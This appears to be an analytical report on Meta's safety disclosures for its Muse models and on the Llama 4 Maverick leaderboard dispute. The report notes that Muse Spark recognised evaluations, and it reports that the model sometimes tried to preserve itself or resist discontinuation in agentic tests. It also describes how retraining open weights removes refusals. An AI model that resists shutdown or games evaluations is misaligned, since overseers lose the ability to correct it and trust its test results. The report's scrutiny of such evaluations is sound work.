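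The report contained much more information than the Llama 4 card, including results that Meta had no commercial reason to advertise. An automated attacker that adapted its approach over several turns of conversation got Muse Spark to break Meta's content rules 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any model the group had previously examined. Meta's follow-up found that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, and none of those three concerned dangerous capabilities or the launch decision. Meta also conceded that a sufficiently strategic model could make an evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out.

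Muse Spark's result on Agentic Misalignment, a test of harmful behaviour when a model acts on its own, deserves more suspicion. Muse Spark scored 47.7%, and Meta had given 50% in the framework as an example of the highest acceptable score. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.4%. Meta published the limit a day before it launched the model, so readers cannot tell whether it chose the limit before or after seeing the score. Meta did acknowledge that the model sometimes tried to preserve itself or resist being discontinued in these tests.

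Meta continued to publish reports for a while. In June, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) covered another mode of the model and found the existing safeguards adequate. In July, Meta offered Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* could not rule out a high rating, before safeguards, in cybersecurity or in chemistry and biology. The April report had treated attacks through connected tools as a problem for future products, and Meta released such a product about three months later.

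### Opening the weights

On 10 August Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer and said it would release those of a Muse Spark model within weeks, as eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reported. That model was Muse Spark 1.2, which had launched with closed weights five days earlier.

Meta distilled Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, from Muse Spark, according to Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026). Meta's promise of a report applies to Glimmer if Glimmer is likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards, such as Muse Spark. Glimmer is much smaller than Muse Spark and may well contain less knowledge about weapons, but outsiders would need test results to be sure.

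Meta kept its strongest models closed. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would also release the weights, Constantin reported. In October it introduced Muse Wonder, also closed. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) places Wonder behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and level with the best models from OpenAI and Google. The promise of a report clearly applies to a new model this strong.

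A few days later, on 15 October, Meta released Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the model that Meta had promised in August. The model has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active for each token. Lambert estimates that the extra safety training lowered its score on Artificial Analysis's index by only about one point, and he doubts the theory that this training "broke" the model.

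The licence is much stricter than Glimmer's. According to Lambert, products that use the model must display "Built with Muse", and companies that make more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement to deploy it. Users must also accept a policy on permitted uses. But the licence allows internal research, so it should not prevent most inspection.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the safety case in a few sentences. Meta gave the model extra safety training, tested it for the most severe risks and found that it "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". The post links to the model card for detailed results, and Meta promises a full evaluation report "soon". The post does not give the model's rating before safeguards. The framework is now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, its third name,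 and the post does not explain what else has changed. In the second version, Meta had promised to publish a log of changes with each revision.

People could download the model before they could read the full report. Searches have not found that report, but Meta may still have published it. The card may satisfy SB 53 if it contains the required summaries. The delay is harder to reconcile with Meta's promise to update a report promptly when a closed model becomes open, because the earlier safety case no longer holds once the model is open.

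A company that hosts a model can filter its inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious users, close their accounts, fix weaknesses as they appear, and train the model to refuse harmful requests. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters, and nobody at the company sees what that person asks. Further training can weaken or remove the refusals, and the developer cannot recall the downloaded copies.

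Much of the protection that lowered Muse Spark's risk from high to moderate in April depended on Meta running the model. Lambert quotes the Muse Spark Open card, in which Meta says the extra training makes the model more robust "without system guardrails" and recommends that developers add their own guardrails. Someone planning an attack won't add them, even if careful businesses do. Unless the open version was less dangerous to begin with, Meta had to show that safeguards inside the weights were enough against someone free to retrain the model. The second version of the framework required this kind of test, including extra training in dangerous subjects to estimate the most a model could do. Readers would expect to find the result in the full report.

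Meta's best defence is that attackers already had alternatives. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. In April, Meta's report already showed one unnamed open model matching Muse Spark on the practical steps of carrying out a chemical or biological attack and beating it on biological threats, 56.3 to 50.0. Releasing Muse Spark Open may therefore have added little danger. But this argument relies on the 2025 baseline, which Meta dropped in the second version of its framework. If Meta relied on this argument in October, it should say so.

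Outsiders can test the safeguards by running refusal tests on Muse Spark Open, training it further and running the tests again. PyTorch announced support for such training on the day of the release. But if the safeguards are easy to remove, attackers will be able to discover this as soon as researchers can.

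## The unreleased Llama 4 version on LMArena

The score Meta advertised for the unreleased version of Maverick came from LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models.

### How LMArena turns votes into scores

On LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, reads two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. The site opened as Chatbot Arena in May 2023 and had collected about three million votes by spring 2025. Visitors write their own prompts, so a developer can't prepare a model by having it memorise a fixed list of answers.

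Counting wins alone would be unfair, since some models face stronger opponents than others. LMArena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a strength $\beta$ and looks for the strengths that best fit all the votes. The probability that model A beats model B is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B)}}$$

To get the Arena score, LMArena multiplies $\beta$ by $400/\ln 10$ and adds a constant. For two models whose scores are $D$ points apart, the higher one's chance of winning is therefore

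$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

A lead of 10 points means winning 51% of votes, 100 points means 64%, and 400 points means 91%. Each score also has an error margin, because luck affects the results of any limited number of votes.

The score measures what visitors like, and they may prefer a long, cheerful answer to a short one that is just as correct. LMArena's optional style control setting estimates the effect of length and formatting and removes it.

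### The launch and the lower rank

Meta released Scout and Maverick on Saturday 5 April. It advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for Maverick, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). That score put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In small print, Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" that it had "optimized for conversationality". LMArena listed this version as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. The downloadable version was Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct.

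Testers soon reported that Maverick did noticeably worse elsewhere than on LMArena, even with the system prompt Meta recommended. The experimental version wrote longer answers, with more formatting and frequent emojis. The Decoder reported that the experimental version fell from second place to fifth with style control switched on.

LMArena responded within three days by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes, so that people could judge for themselves. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also promised to rank the released Maverick and update its rules.

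The released Maverick entered the leaderboard later that week in 32nd place. According to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025), it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. A low rank doesn't prove a model is bad. The Decoder pointed out that scores often differ only slightly, and that Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked below an older Qwen model.

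News reports gave the released version's rank but not its score, though the spacing of other models allows a rough estimate of how far it scored below the experimental version. In one trial on LMArena, described below, nine models fell between two scores 38 points apart, or about one model every four points. At that spacing, a drop of 30 places would be about 120 points, and the experimental version would beat the released one in about two votes out of three. The real gap could be quite different, because models are not evenly spaced.

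### What critics accused Meta of

Critics accused Meta of ranking a model it hadn't released, of privately trying out many versions, and of training Llama 4 on test questions. The evidence is stronger for some of these charges than for others.

Meta did not deny that the model ranked on LMArena differed from the one it released. Its spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and that the ranked version "also performs well on LMArena". Gabriel added that Meta had released its open-source version and looked forward to seeing how developers would customise it. These comments do not explain why Meta used the experimental version's score to promote the released one.

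The Verge found nothing in LMArena's rules that explicitly forbade what Meta did, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules did not specifically ban testing customised versions. heise was right about testing, since the rules that LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site, had published a year earlier let developers test unreleased models anonymously. But the site would then share the results privately with the developer and remove the model. The public leaderboard was only for models that other people could use, through open weights, a paid connection or a service such as a chatbot.

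The experimental Maverick does not appear to have met any of those conditions. As Willison complained to The Verge, "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on." LMArena therefore seems to have broken its own listing rule, and it shares the blame. It may have assumed the experimental version was the one Meta was about to release, since the rules didn't require Meta to confirm this.

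Meta has said much less about privately testing many versions. When researchers published evidence of this at the end of April, TechCrunch asked Meta for comment and got no immediate response. Gabriel's earlier remark about custom variants suggests that such testing was routine.

Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test questions: "that's simply not true and we would never do that". The LMArena score is not evidence against him, because LMArena has no fixed set of questions. His statement is best read as a denial of deliberate training. As heise online pointed out, developers collect so much text from the web that common test questions often end up in it anyway.

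In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, and that the team had improved its scores by using different models for different benchmarks. He said Zuckerberg was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved. According to *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’* (Small, 2026), LeCun also said that Zuckerberg sidelined Meta's whole generative AI organisation.

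LeCun had little reason to be kind to Meta, since he was leaving to start his own company and in the same interview criticised the boss Meta had given him. But he was a senior insider, and his remark about different models matches what Meta had already conceded about LMArena. He went further and spoke of several benchmarks, though the published extracts don't name them. He did not say that anyone had trained on test questions, so his remarks do not contradict Al-Dahle.

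### The 27 private versions

The evidence about private testing comes mainly from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025). They combined records of about two million battles and studied 243 public models from 42 developers. LMArena appeared to leave unreleased models out of its published data, so they also collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025, in which they asked the anonymous models who they were.

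In the run-up to Llama 4, the researchers found 27 models whose answers identified them as Meta's, compared with ten from Google and seven from Amazon. They found 16 more Meta models on LMArena's separate leaderboard for questions about images.

The count of 27 models is an estimate, because a model can be wrong about who made it and a few of the 27 identified themselves only once or twice. Nvidia's models also call themselves a kind of Llama, because Nvidia builds them from Meta's weights, but the researchers counted those separately. In its reply, LMArena disputed several of the study's other figures, but not the count of 27.

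Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete with Meta's on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and said they had begun the study after noticing that a Cohere model appeared in fewer battles than its closed rivals. Their tie to Cohere is a good reason to check their conclusions carefully, but anyone on the site at the time could have collected the answers they used to count Meta's versions.

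Singh and colleagues argued that a developer who tests many versions and publishes only the best score gains an unfair advantage. In their simulation, a developer's versions averaged 1200 points, and the best of 20 scored about 50 points above that average. A summary in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from just ten versions, which doesn't fit this result.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also tested the effect of entering several versions of a model on the real site, using Cohere's own models. The researchers entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. They then entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

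The error margins were about 20 points either way for the identical copies and between 18 and 29 points for the larger models. They overlap in both pairs, so chance could explain the differences. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly makes this objection about the identical copies. But a developer who can pick the luckier copy still moves up several places in the public table, at least until more votes come in.

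### Luck or real differences between versions

LMArena estimated the gain from private testing at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It said that this gain disappears as new visitors vote, and that the simulation showed larger gains because it used an arbitrarily chosen variance.

Suppose a developer tests $N$ versions whose measured scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best score will exceed the average by about

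$$c_N \times \sigma$$

where $c_N$ depends only on the number of versions. It is about 1.87 for 20 versions, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. Dividing each side's claimed gain by the right $c_N$ gives the spread that the claim assumes, and from that the gain Meta could expect from 27 versions.

| | Claimed gain | Implied spread $\sigma$ | Gain from 27 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 11 points from 50 versions | About 5 points | About 10 points |
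| Singh and colleagues | 50 points from 20 versions | About 27 points | About 54 points |

The spread in LMArena's scores is close to what luck alone would produce. By Singh and colleagues' formula, the random error in a score after $n$ votes is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. If all the versions are equally good, the winner leads only by luck, and its lead shrinks as more people vote.

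A spread of 27 points is far more than luck would produce after 3,000 votes, so people would have to like some versions more than others. The winner would then keep its lead as more people voted. The dispute therefore depends on how much a developer's versions differ. As LMArena complained, Singh and colleagues chose the spread in their simulation, but LMArena's own figure applies only when the versions hardly differ.

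Meta's versions probably differed. When asked about their identity, most answered in a few words, such as "Llama, trained by Meta." One code-named "spider" called it a "refreshingly direct question" and replied with several paragraphs. According to The Decoder, LMArena told critics that versions often vary in ability. If so, choosing among them gives a lasting gain, which can be well above 11 points.

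LMArena accepts this because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is a reasonable defence of private testing when the developer releases the winner, since the public gets the model people preferred. Smaller developers could still object that a company able to test 27 versions may overtake a rival whose models are better on average but who enters only one. The defence doesn't cover Maverick, because Meta published the score of a version it didn't release.

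Picking the best of 27 versions would give a lead over an average version of 10 points by LMArena's figure (a 51% chance of winning a vote), or 54 points by the larger figure (58%). Both leads are far below the rough estimate of 120 points for Maverick's fall. But the released Maverick might have been below average. With the larger spread, the worst of 27 versions would trail the best by about 108 points, which is close enough to the estimate that arithmetic alone can't rule out selection as the explanation. A simpler explanation is that Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation, as the company itself said.

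Meta and LMArena could settle much of this dispute by publishing the scores of all 27 versions. Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish such scores, but according to TechCrunch, LMArena replied that showing scores for pre-release models "makes no sense".

### Whether this was selective disclosure

Selective disclosure means publishing favourable results while omitting others that would change the reader's judgement. Meta can say that it did not hide what it had done, because the model's name included "Experimental" and the small print described a special chat version. Private testing was also common. LMArena (2025) counted more than 300 pre-release evaluations in its first two years, and The Decoder thought it likely that other developers also tuned their models for the leaderboard.

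But a reader of the announcement would naturally have taken 1417 as the score of the released model. Meta disclosed in the small print that the versions differed, but not that the difference was worth about 30 places. Only Meta and LMArena know whether Meta had tested the released version on LMArena. If it had, it left out a result that would have changed people's minds, which would clearly be selective disclosure. If it hadn't, it would have been careless to advertise a score without knowing whether the released model could match it.

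The charge of selective disclosure is weaker for the other private versions, because companies routinely discard weak versions and nobody expects them to publish a score for each. Those scores matter here mainly because readers need to know how many versions a company tested to get a winning score.

Open weights helped expose the problem. Anyone could run the released Maverick and compare it with the advertised model, and LMArena could add it to the leaderboard from the public download. With a closed model, outsiders have to trust that the company's service runs the version that earned the score. Singh and colleagues noted that LMArena did not guarantee this. But nobody outside Meta could examine the experimental Maverick. The public has only its published answers, which show how it wrote but not how Meta trained it to write that way.

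### How the leaderboard's rules have changed

In a mid-2025 version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena first made explicit its existing practice of letting every developer test multiple versions before release, as far as LMArena's systems allow. It also promised to publish a list of retired models and, from July 2025, all the votes behind the leaderboard. In its current policy, the site, now called Arena, no longer promises to publish all the votes and says only that it releases a fraction of its data.

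By April 2026, Arena had closed the loophole that Meta used. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena lists an unreleased model only if the developer publicly commits to making it available within two weeks. The developer must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, which Meta could not truthfully have done for the experimental Maverick. If the tested and released models turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

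Arena has also partly addressed the problem of lucky winners. If a model collected votes before its release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This warning is useful because a score can appear after as few as 1,000 votes, when the random error is about 11 points. With that much error, the best of 27 equally good versions would start with a lead of about 22 points through luck alone.

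Arena still hasn't adopted the main reform that Singh and colleagues wanted. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the current version of its rules, lets developers test several versions of a model and receive the results privately. Arena sets no fixed limit on the number of versions and does not require developers to publish the losing scores.

Arena now records changes to its rankings in a public *Leaderboard Changelog*. According to the log, Arena added Muse Glimmer to two leaderboards on 10 August 2026, the day Meta released the model's weights. It added Muse Spark 1.2 to another leaderboard on 20 August, while that model was still closed. As of 26 October, the log had no separate entry for Muse Spark Open, the downloadable version that Meta had given extra safety training.
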